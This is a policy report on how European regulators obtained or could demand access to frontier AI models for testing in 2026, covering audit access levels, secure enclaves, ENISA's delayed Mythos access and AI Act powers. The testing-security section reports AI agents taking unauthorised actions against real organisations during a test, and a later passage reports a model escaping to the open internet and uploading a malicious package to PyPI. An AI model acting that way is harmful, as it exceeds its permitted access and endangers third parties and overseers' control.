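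| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. At level 2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, interview staff from several departments and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. That last check would help any regulator that receives a special copy for testing.

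### What counts as "appropriate" access under the Code

The Code of Practice does not define "appropriate" access, but it recognises three standards of practice. "Best practice" is what providers generally accept as the best way to deal with systemic risk, "the state of the art" goes further, and "more innovative" methods go beyond that. Charnock and colleagues match an access level to each standard.

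| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, versions from different stages of training, a helpful-only version, visible reasoning, filters on or off | Built-in instructions and tools, an outline of training topics, basic statements about internal tests, data on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
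| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, output probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and the filters' responses | AL1 plus detailed test methods and the settings used in the product | At least 20 business days | State of the art | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients, custom training methods and direct access to the filters | AL2 plus full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | More innovative | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

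The lowest level gives evaluators far more access than a public account. It includes a version of the model with few safeguards, partly on the argument that the Code requires signatories to offer evaluators one after release, and offering it earlier should be no riskier. Charnock and colleagues believe leading companies could offer AL2 now, and they cite precedents. OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune models and see output probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes details of how their filters work. The evidence for AL3 comes mainly from research with open models.

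In practice, access has fallen short of even AL1. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, a quarter of the minimum time. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time, because evaluators can use output probabilities to get reliable estimates from fewer queries. Extra documents help much less if evaluators don't have time to read them.

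Charnock and colleagues based the levels on public information and acknowledge that others could interpret the Code differently. A bigger difficulty is that if the Code's "best practice" means what companies generally accept, companies can keep the standard low by all offering little access. The AI Office could avoid this by publishing its own list of the access it expects for each kind of risk. When it tests a model itself, it can specify the access in its decision instead of relying on the Code's standard.

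### Protecting the model and the tests

Companies have several reasons to be nervous about deep access. BSA warned that the weights could be stolen. An evaluator's notes can also be dangerous if they explain how to get around a filter, and evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry trade secrets from one to another.

Tlaie and Farrell rank the threats to remote testing by the attacker's resources and by how much deliberate effort the harm requires. The threats range from an evaluator accidentally posting a password-like API key online to a government breaking into the testing system to steal the weights. An incident in April 2026 fell between these extremes. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a group gained access to Mythos Preview partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group was not using the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic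 said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment, according to The Next Web. The incident is still an awkward precedent for any regulator that wants to bring in outside experts.

Tlaie and Farrell consider testing on the company's premises the most secure option, because the weights never leave. They think compulsory inspections across borders are unrealistic without an international body, since governments might suspect foreign inspectors of spying, but they see voluntary visits as a workable start. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from company mergers, in which a small "clean team" examines confidential material in an isolated "clean room". Team members take no part in decisions where what they learned would create a conflict of interest. A simpler option is to issue monitored laptops for the purpose.

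Remote interfaces can also let an evaluator fine-tune the model or read its activations while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In a system from the nonprofit OpenMined, described in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), the model's owner approves each question a researcher submits before it runs. This protects the company but may also reveal the test to it. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in outside evaluations, argues that evaluators need confidentiality as much as companies do and that existing methods serve evaluators badly.

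Secure enclaves, isolated parts of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read, can protect both the developer and the evaluator. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising technical solution but did not know whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early trial that OpenMined ran with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic, using an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own.

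By August 2026 the method worked on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google DeepMind (2026) described "double-blind" evaluations in which the auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested the model with unpublished questions in an enclave on Google's cloud. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's answers.

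An enclave could help settle the argument over whether the Commission should make companies disable their logs during a test, because it can keep the questions secret without leaving the weights unguarded. But evaluators in the pilot still saw only the model's answers, so the method made shallow access safer without making it deeper. The model was also small, and a regulator would want to see the method work on a frontier model and on attempts that run for tens of millions of tokens.

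Legal and personnel checks address some risks that technical safeguards can't. Charnock and colleagues recommend background screening, confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and access only to what each person's task requires. Tlaie and Farrell add that confidentiality rules must not prevent whistleblowing by evaluators.

Evaluators also have to protect the public from the model they are testing. In July 2026, AI agents in 10 of 122 runs of a UK AISI cybersecurity test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute had switched off the companies' misuse filters and given the agents internet access to measure their full abilities. It found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but has since begun to add tighter network controls and live monitoring. Nearly all the actions came from Mythos 5, which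 ENISA had access to by September. A European body that asks for a version with fewer safeguards should have similar controls in place before its first test.

### When shallow access is enough

Showing that a model can do something takes less evidence than showing that it can't. One verified success is enough, however limited the tester's access. AISI did not need Mythos's weights to establish that the model could take over a simulated network. A regulator that wants to show a danger exists, compare two models on the same exercises, or check the safeguards on a product already on sale usually needs only an interface that allows enough attempts. The same access is usually enough to assess a minor update to a model the regulator has already examined closely.

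Deeper access is worth its risks when a decision depends on a negative finding, such as that a model cannot help to build a weapon or has no hidden trigger. Even then, an evaluator should normally start with many long attempts on a helpful-only version of the model with the filters switched off. If the score is well above the danger threshold, the evaluator can conclude that the model needs stronger safeguards without access to the weights. If the score is just below the threshold, fine-tuning is the obvious next step, because it takes the fewest resources to find out whether a little more effort would push the model over.

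## How European bodies obtained access in 2026, and what the delays and gaps cost

Every publicly reported test of a closed frontier model by a European public body in 2026 depended on the company's consent. UK AISI had Anthropic's consent in April, when the company announced Mythos Preview. ENISA waited until September, when it received a later version of the model. The AI Office, the only one of the three that can enforce the AI Act, does not appear to have tested either version.

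### Offers and talks, April to June

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and reserved it for members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that find and repair flaws in important software before attackers can exploit them. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reported that the project had more than forty members, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. UK AISI was the only recipient outside the United States, according to the Slovak news site info.sk (2026).

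The Commission spent April and May in discussions. On 7 May its spokesman Thomas Regnier called on Anthropic to be transparent and reduce the risks its services might create. He denied that the dispute was about access, saying the EU had already passed laws to deal with such risks, according to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026). This was a weak answer because the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act against Anthropic. Meanwhile, Spain had asked the Commission for more coordination on Mythos.

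Four days later, OpenAI confirmed that it would give European partners GPT-5.5 Cyber, a version of its latest model. Regnier welcomed the offer and said that talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. Pressure on Anthropic also came from outside the Commission. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană cere acces la Inteligenţa Artificială avansată* reported that Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have access to Mythos so that they could compete on equal terms. Several American banks already had the model. In the same month, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

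Over the weekend before 1 June, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, which would make ENISA the first EU agency with access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On 1 June, Regnier welcomed "the latest developments on potential future access", CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* reported. The wording was cautious because the two sides had not agreed on terms. An ENISA official confirmed that the agency could not yet use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

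### The American export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic introduced two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Fable 5 was the version for the general public, with stronger safeguards. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

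Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that the government had not explained its security concern in detail. Anthropic believed the concern was about a narrow method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards and argued that this did not justify recalling the model.

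The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the order unprecedented. The department had treated using a model through an API as an export, although it had said in published opinions that remote use of cloud software is not one. It relied partly on a rule against helping military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied the order to all foreigners worldwide. The European Commission responded on 14 June that the controls should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

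ENISA and Anthropic kept negotiating and met in San Francisco on 18 June (Leodex, *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls*, 2026). On 26 June, the US government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 trusted American organisations (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026). The government ended the export controls on both models on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026). Fable 5 returned to general sale, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*).

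The US government also imposed restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model and then withdrew them, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*.

Press reports from the summer disagree about whether ENISA already had Mythos. On 17 June, CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a think-tank commentary, listed ENISA among the organisations with access. On 7 July, Bertuzzi's *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) reported that the agency had gained restricted access. Both probably mistook the offer of access for access itself, since the Commission did not confirm any access until 10 September.

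OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with a warning about its hacking abilities, and ENISA had access within about a week. On 10 September, Regnier announced that ENISA was also testing Mythos 5. According to The New Indian Express, he added that ENISA had previously received OpenAI's latest models. It is unclear when the agency received GPT-5.5 Cyber or whether it tested that model.

### The terms, as far as anyone has disclosed them

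Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has published the agreement on Mythos 5.

| Tester and model | Basis | Wait after the model's announcement or release | Known terms | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, Mythos Preview | Voluntary | Days or weeks | Enough computing time for long simulated attacks | Yes, from April |
| ENISA, Mythos 5 | Voluntary | About three months | Defensive use only; excludes version 5.1 | None found by early December |
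| ENISA, GPT-6 Astra | No legal order reported | About a week | Not disclosed | None found by early December |

The phrase "defensive use" clearly covers searching with Mythos 5 for flaws in software that European governments depend on. It may also cover measuring how well the model attacks a simulated network, since the purpose would be to prepare defenders. It is less clear whether ENISA may try to break the model's safeguards and publish the methods that work. Regnier said that ENISA was "testing" the model, which could describe any of these activities.

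The depth of access is equally uncertain. The Next Web pointed out that neither side has said which configuration of the model ENISA received. Without knowing the configuration, outsiders couldn't tell whether a poor score reflected the model or its filters. The version number wouldn't tell them either, because a company can supply the same model with different safeguards to different customers.

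The Commission's power to demand access to models comes from Article 92 of the AI Act. The Next Web linked the tests to Article 55, which it described as letting regulators examine models with systemic risk, but that article lists providers' duties. There is no public sign that the Commission used its power under Article 92, and The Next Web called the arrangement with Anthropic voluntary.

The prospect of an order may still have helped. Before the negotiations ended, the Commission had said it would seek access to models if necessary, and Regnier's announcement came 39 days after the Commission's powers began. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before those powers began, and OpenAI had made its own even earlier. The Commission has not said whether this pressure led to the agreement.

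An order might not have been faster either. The Commission would have had to consult the AI Board, and Anthropic could have disputed whether a model available only to approved American organisations was on the EU market.

It isn't known whether the AI Office may use ENISA's results. Anthropic had told Project Glasswing members by June that they could share their findings with outsiders, including regulators and the press, so ENISA could probably tell the AI Office about a flaw that Mythos found in a piece of software. But a separate confidentiality clause might cover a detailed account of how the model's own safeguards failed.

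In October, the AI Office was still pursuing the summer's incidents through written questions, as Bot Mutiny reported. On 9 September, Anthropic had published an assessment showing that four of its models, including Mythos 5, had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. One EU body was testing Mythos 5 while another was writing to Anthropic about similar behaviour, and neither has said whether they were exchanging results.

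### How long ENISA waited

Regnier's announcement came 156 days after Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview, 101 days after the Commission first welcomed possible access on 1 June, and 93 days after Mythos 5 appeared. The actual delay by each measure may be slightly shorter, because ENISA was already testing when he spoke.

METR, the American evaluation group, provides a way to translate these periods into technical progress. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimates that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software, and METR measures their length by the time a skilled person would need. Over *t* months, task length therefore grows by a factor of:

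2^(*t* / 3.6)

On this trend, the length of tasks the best models can complete grows by a factor of about 2.6 over five months. If they could complete ten-hour tasks when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, they would be able to complete tasks of about 26 hours by the time ENISA had a model to test. The expected growth was a factor of 1.9 over the 101 days from 1 June, and only about 5 percent over the week that ENISA waited for GPT-6 Astra.

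This is a general trend, not a measurement of Mythos. METR's estimate concerns tasks that a model completes half the time, and few of them resemble an attack on a defended network. The cybersecurity action plan that the Commission adopted in July cites UK AISI's finding that the length of hacking tasks models can complete has also been doubling within months, though the rate may differ from METR's.

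The five-month figure also makes ENISA's position look worse than it was, because ENISA received a model introduced in June, not the one from April. Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen* and some other reports wrongly dated Mythos 5 to April. ENISA was three months behind the release of the model it tested, which gives a factor of 1.8. However, defenders who had hoped to learn about Mythos in April did wait five months.

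### What held up access

Dividing the 156 days into stages makes the competing explanations easier to test.

| Period | Days | Obstacle according to public reports |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April to 1 June | 55 | Anthropic had not confirmed an offer to any EU body |
| 1 June to 12 June | 11 | The two sides had not agreed on terms or security arrangements |
| 12 June to 30 June | 18 | US export controls barred all foreign nationals |
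| 30 June to 10 September | 72 | Disputed terms and continued uncertainty over foreign access |

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos because of the risk of misuse. That is a good reason not to sell the model to the public, since a criminal could use it to search for flaws in a hospital's software as easily as the hospital could. But it doesn't explain why ENISA, a public cybersecurity agency, had to wait while private companies and UK AISI had access. Anthropic later expanded Project Glasswing to about 200 organisations, including NATO. Adding ENISA to a group that large probably carried little risk compared with what the company had already accepted.

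Anthropic may have trusted UK AISI more because it knew the institute's work. AISI has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023, so it could test the model as soon as it arrived. Bertuzzi suggests another reason, that leading companies have preferred to work with AISI because it has no regulatory power. ENISA can't enforce the AI Act either, which may have made it a more acceptable recipient than the AI Office. Neither company has confirmed this, but the preference would make sense for a company that wants outside testing without giving its regulator evidence.

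The risk of a leak, which the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April had shown to be real, explains some of the delay. Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, reported that a source close to the talks said in June that the priority was an "appropriate framework guaranteeing secure access". European bodies therefore had some of the work to do themselves. A careful agency would need time to decide which staff could use the model, where to store the results, and what to do if an account was stolen.

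These preparations are unlikely to have taken all summer, because ENISA was ready to use GPT-6 Astra within a week of its release. The comparison is imperfect, since OpenAI had already released Astra while Anthropic was still limiting Mythos 5 to selected organisations, so one more user posed less risk to OpenAI. Still, ENISA clearly had some system for handling a powerful hacking model by early September. It also gained access to Mythos 5 before finishing the secure testing platform it is building with the Joint Research Centre, due by the end of 2026, so the finished platform cannot have been a condition of access.

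According to Info.sk, the two sides still had to settle what access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return, which may have been another obstacle. No other outlet seems to have confirmed this. If it is true, European caution was justified, because a company the Commission supervises would have gained access to the Commission's or ENISA's own computers.

US policy accounts for the 18 days of export controls. It may also account for much of the period that followed, since Business Standard reported that foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained "in limbo" after the US government eased its restrictions. Anthropic might have been waiting for informal approval from a government that had just shut down the company's two newest models. Tweakers noted that nobody had explained why ENISA had to wait more than two months after the ban ended. US policy could explain at most the 90 days from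 12 June, but not the 66 days before that, when Anthropic was free to give ENISA the model and did not.

The remaining explanation is the months of wrangling that Business Standard described over the type and scope of ENISA's access. It is the only explanation that fits both the days before the export controls and the 72 days after them, but it is also the vaguest. Anthropic may have wanted to keep ENISA from testing safeguards, or ENISA may have asked for a version without them. Until one side publishes its account, outsiders can't tell which side was being unreasonable.

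### What the delay cost

The delay in access first affected ENISA's advice. In July, ENISA (2026) issued recommendations to national authorities, companies and policymakers on preparing for attacks at machine speed. It had not yet tested Mythos, and it cited security companies' blogs for some of its background. The agency called the recommendations initial and planned to refine them. Much of the advice would probably have been the same with access, because organisations don't need a test of Mythos to know that they should fix their software faster. But with access, ENISA could have learned which kinds of system to worry about first.

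The EU's official 2026 threat assessment also leaves out the effect of AI. ENISA kept the cyber threat level at "substantial" for the two years to July but was still evaluating how AI had affected it, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). Late access to Mythos doesn't fully explain the omission, since the assessment period ended before September and ENISA might have needed more time anyway. But if ENISA had started testing in April, it would have had three months of evidence before the period ended.

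Earlier access may have made little practical difference. In ENISA's survey, 45 percent of companies that manage computer services for others took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems. If ENISA had used Mythos to find a dangerous flaw in April, many of these companies would still have been exposed in July. ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, said in ERR News' *EU cybersecurity chief* on 1 October that the latest models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but not at repairing them.

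But slow repairs also make early warning more valuable. A company that needs 100 days to install a patch will finish by mid-July if it gets the patch in early April, but not until mid-December if it gets it in early September. Attackers can often exploit a newly disclosed flaw within days.

Europe benefited from others' work while ENISA waited. Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 critical software flaws in a month, according to Techzine, and some were in free software used worldwide. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 17-year-old one in the related system FreeBSD. When the developers of such a system fix a flaw, European and American users get the same update. But American partners had much less reason to examine the software that runs, say, a Baltic port or a national electronic identity card system. Delays in examining such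 software are the most plausible direct loss to European defenders, but nobody has measured them.

European regulators lost less information about Mythos itself than their lack of access might suggest. UK AISI published its first results in April, and they were available to officials in Brussels. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, said that her office's own analysis had found "significant capabilities", even though its talks with Anthropic had not produced access, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The office could therefore recognise that Mythos was dangerous without testing it, but it couldn't check the British results, run exercises based on European infrastructure, or test abilities that UK AISI had not reported on.

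### What partial access leaves out

The exclusion of Mythos 5.1 matters most for judging Anthropic's safeguards. Version 5.1 has different safeguards from Mythos 5, according to The Next Web, so testing how often Mythos 5 refuses dangerous requests would reveal little about how often version 5.1 does. Results on hacking skill may carry over better, but ENISA would have to test version 5.1 to know. Anthropic also refused UK AISI access to version 5.1, according to a person familiar with the matter, so it was not singling out the EU.

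ENISA's remit creates a more lasting gap, because a cybersecurity agency has no particular reason to investigate whether Mythos 5 could help someone make a biological weapon or manipulate voters. Sioli said that the model's hacking skill had risen because its other capabilities had "increased significantly", and that this worried her because other companies' models would follow. If she is right, a good score on hacking exercises is a reason to look for dangerous abilities in other fields, and ENISA's tests were not set up to find them.

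If ENISA nonetheless found something alarming, such as a simple way to make Mythos 5 attack a power station, it could warn Anthropic and the operators of similar power stations, but it couldn't order Anthropic to do anything. It would have to pass the finding to the AI Office, if its agreement allowed this. Because ENISA's voluntary test does not count as an evaluation under Article 92, the AI Office might then have to request access and repeat much of ENISA's work before it could act.

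Access by agreement also treats companies unevenly. By September, OpenAI had opened several models to ENISA and Anthropic had opened one after a long negotiation, but there were no public reports of access to closed models from Google, Meta or xAI. Companies that cooperate give an EU agency more chances to find their faults, and so risk embarrassment that other companies avoid. ENISA also can't fairly compare OpenAI's Astra with Anthropic's Mythos 5 unless it received them with similar safeguards and can give them similar amounts of computing time. Otherwise, Astra might look more dangerous simply because OpenAI gave more generous access.

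National authorities have even less access. They can receive ENISA's recommendations, and Project Glasswing's rules appear to let ENISA share at least some findings with them. But as far as anyone has disclosed, they can't run their own tests under ENISA's agreement. If Spain's authorities wanted to know whether Mythos 5 could break into a control system found only in Spanish power stations, they would have to ask ENISA to run the test. ENISA would then have to decide whether the request counted as defensive use, and the authorities might receive a summary without the details they needed to repair the system.

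Project Glasswing's written rules allow broad sharing, so Anthropic may not have forbidden ENISA to talk to the member states, but neither national officials nor the public can check whether it has. A clear list of what ENISA may share, and with whom, would be easy for Anthropic to provide and would let a national authority plan around the gaps.

### Dependence on Washington

The export controls showed that even a company that wants to cooperate with European regulators can lose the right to do so in an afternoon. Better relations with Anthropic can't remove that risk. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday and announced the shutdown the same day.

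In its July action plan, the European Commission complained that access to frontier models often depends on "non-European decisions" and that the criteria often lack transparency. It promised a blueprint for access to advanced models in *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Record reports that the blueprint will include measures for cases in which a company or foreign government cuts Europe off. The plan has no legal force, and no European document can oblige the US government to issue a licence.

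The same weakness affects the Commission's powers. If the US government restored its controls and the Commission then ordered Anthropic to open Mythos 5 for testing, the company could face an American penalty if it complied and a European fine if it refused. Anthropic would argue that American law had left it no choice. American officials could resolve the conflict by licensing the test, as they did for the trusted American organisations in June, but the Commission would depend on them to do so.

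The controls might not survive a challenge in court. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn them, arguing that the government had exceeded its legal authority. Mayer Brown noted that a bill in Congress would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access, which suggests the department may not have that power yet. But lawsuits take months, and the government made Mythos 5 unavailable to ENISA in June with a single letter.

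## What national authorities can demand under the AI Act and other laws

ENISA had a model to test by September 2026. There is no public report of a national authority in the EU testing Mythos, and the AI Act gives national authorities no general power to demand a model. Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, but national market surveillance authorities can learn a lot about a model by investigating a product that contains it.

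In a hypothetical case from 2028, a national authority receives complaints that a recruitment tool, which scores CVs for employers, ranks applicants with foreign names too low. A local software company makes the tool, but the scoring depends on an American developer's GPAI model, accessed through an API. The authority wants to know whether the tool discriminates and, if so, whether the model is the cause.

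The case has to be set in the future because the high-risk rules don't cover recruitment tools until December 2027. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, the rules will cover a tool already on the market by then only if its maker significantly changes the design afterwards. Moving the tool to a new underlying model might well count. If it does, few tools would stay exempt for long, because developers often retire old models.

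For now, national authorities can enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules for systems outside the AI Office's remit, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* explains. A tool that inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews could break the ban on emotion recognition at work. A tool that only ranked applicants unfairly would not break these rules, though it could break data-protection or discrimination law.

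### Investigating the tool

Article 74 entitles the authority to "full access" to the tool's documentation and to the data its maker used for training, validation and testing, where relevant and necessary for the authority's work. For example, the maker may have adjusted the scoring using past hiring decisions, and those records could reveal an old bias. But the maker can't hand over the American developer's training data, which it doesn't have.

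The authority can also demand the tool's source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted other tests and audits or found them insufficient. In this case, the code would show the instructions the tool sends to the model with each CV and how it turns the reply into a score. It would not include the model weights, which stay on the developer's servers.

An older law, the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, may be more useful. The AI Act extends it to AI systems, and it lets authorities obtain samples of a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. Article 74 of the AI Act allows them to do this remotely. The authority can therefore subscribe to the recruitment tool as an ordinary employer would, so the maker has no chance to prepare a special version for the regulator.

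Suppose the authority writes 1,000 CVs and submits each one twice, once with a local name and once with a foreign one. The tool recommends 300 CVs under the local name and 240 under the foreign name, including 210 under both. That leaves 90 recommended only under the local name and 30 only under the foreign name. If names made no difference, these 120 CVs would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million tests. Random variation in the model's answers doesn't weaken the evidence that names matter, because it would affect both names equally.

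The authority has now shown that the tool discriminates, without anyone examining the model's internals. To find the cause, it could buy ordinary access to the model and submit the same CVs with neutral instructions. If the gap remained, the model would be the likely source, but if it disappeared, the authority should look at the tool maker's instructions and data. However, the model's developer may have updated the model since the complaints, or withdrawn the version that scored the applicants.

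### Questions about the model

If the old version is no longer available, the authority needs the developer's records. Article 53 requires GPAI providers to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and to provide it on request to the AI Office "and the national competent authorities". A foreign provider's EU representative must keep a copy available for ten years. Only the Commission can enforce these duties, so a national authority whose request was ignored would have to turn to the Commission.

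Under the Code of Practice, signatories give this documentation to national authorities only after the AI Office requests it, according to the *Transparency Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of that part of the Code. The AI Office can make the request on a national authority's behalf, but only for items that the authority strictly needs.

The tool's maker may get an answer sooner. Signatories must give companies that build on their models the information needed to understand the models' capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days of a request. The authority could tell the maker to request this information, then examine the reply along with the tool's other documents. Developers can protect their trade secrets, so the reply may contain little about training data.

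If these efforts fail, Article 75(3) lets the authority ask the AI Office to enforce access to the missing information. The AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days, a tight deadline if it doesn't already have the information. The authority receives information rather than access to the model, so if the developer never tested how its model scores CVs in the local language, the documents will not contain that result.

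Under Article 88(2), the authority can ask the Commission to use its own powers over the model, including the power to evaluate it. The request must be necessary and proportionate, and the Act sets no deadline for a reply. The Commission would also need a legal ground for the evaluation. The duties that apply to every GPAI model mainly concern documentation and copyright, and none of them requires equal treatment of job applicants. An evaluation would be easier to justify if the model carried systemic risk and the bias threatened fundamental rights across the EU.

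The authority can act to protect applicants without waiting for any of this. Under Article 79 it can order the maker to correct or withdraw the tool within 15 working days at most. To correct it, the maker might remove names from CVs before they reach the model, or switch to another model. If the maker does nothing, the authority can ban the tool from its national market. If neither another member state nor the Commission objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other national authorities must take appropriate measures too.

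A national authority can therefore stop a harmful product throughout the EU without finding out why the model behaved as it did. But other tools built on the same model may have the same fault, and under the AI Act only the Commission can require the model's developer to address it.

### Products made by the model's own developer

If the American developer sold the recruitment tool itself, the case would go to the AI Office instead of the national authority, because the AI Office supervises most systems built on their provider's own model. The amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 made that role exclusive, even where another company in the same group developed the model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

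The legislators left some of these systems with national authorities. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists systems in regulated products, systems for the administration of justice, and certain systems used by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The amended Act also lists safety components of critical infrastructure. If a frontier developer sold a system that helped run a power grid safely, a national authority would supervise it.

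The AI Office has some stronger powers over these systems than over the models inside them. It can order a company to give access to a system, explain it, and preserve relevant data. It can also impose a penalty of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day that a company refuses to submit to an investigation. For a company with an annual worldwide turnover of €20 billion, that is up to about €2.7 million a day. The rules on access to models contain no comparable daily penalty.

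The AI Office might therefore learn about a model by investigating the chatbot built on it. It would not have to consult the AI Board first, although it must do so before evaluating a model. Article 75a limits use of the information to the purposes of the AI Act, which include supervising GPAI models. But a company would have good grounds to object if the AI Office opened a case about a chatbot's transparency notices and then used it to measure the model's hacking skill.

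National authorities keep a supporting role. They can ask the AI Office to look into a suspected breach, and it has up to four months to say whether it will act. They can carry out inspections for the AI Office on their own territory and lend it staff. They may find it harder to learn about incidents, because providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision report serious incidents to the AI Office, which must forward the information to the authority of the country where the provider or its representative is based. If a tool from a company whose representative is in Dublin harmed people in Lisbon, the amended article would not guarantee that the Portuguese authority received that information.

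### Equality bodies and other defenders of rights

Job applicants rejected by an employer that uses an AI tool may complain to an equality body rather than to a technology regulator. Article 77 of the AI Act gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights access to information about high-risk systems in sensitive fields, including employment. Since the 2026 amendments, these bodies request the information through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain any missing documents from the system's provider or the employer using it.

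If the documents aren't enough to establish whether the tool has broken the law, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test. The authority must organise it within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. That involvement could improve the CV experiment considerably, because the equality body is more likely than the authority to know which surnames, schools or gaps in employment tend to attract discrimination locally. The right covers tests of the high-risk system, but not of the model on its own.

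The Future of Life Institute found that every member state had named its fundamental-rights bodies by June 2026. Only nine had designated both of the other kinds of authority the Act requires, one for market surveillance and one to approve the organisations that certify products. In the remaining countries, an equality body could have the right to request a test even though no authority had been properly appointed to carry it out.

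### Which countries have an authority

Member states had to designate their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed a contact point for only eight of the 27 countries, and three of those designations still awaited final adoption. By November, the Commission counted 16 countries that still had no final decision on their designations, according to the Armenian news site mitk.am.

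| Date and status | Countries |
|---|---|
| April 2026, contact point listed | Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania |
| April 2026, contact point listed but decision pending | Luxembourg, Slovenia, Spain |
| November 2026, no authority chosen | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Slovakia |
| November 2026, provisional choice only | Ten countries, which the report does not name |

That leaves 11 countries that had apparently finished by November, up from five in April. The comparison is rough because the April figure covers contact points and the November figure covers enforcement bodies.

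Announcements don't reliably show whether a country has a working authority. In April, Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) listed Belgium among nine countries that had given their telecoms regulators enforcement powers, but the Commission counted Belgium as undecided in November. Denmark was one of only three countries with a national AI law in April, but in August B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not designated its national supervisor.

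Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against the late countries. The delay has done limited damage so far because the high-risk rules are still a year away, but a new authority needs time to recruit staff and learn how to test AI systems. Requests to the AI Office about products the office supervises must go through a country's official contact point, so a country without one may struggle to make them.

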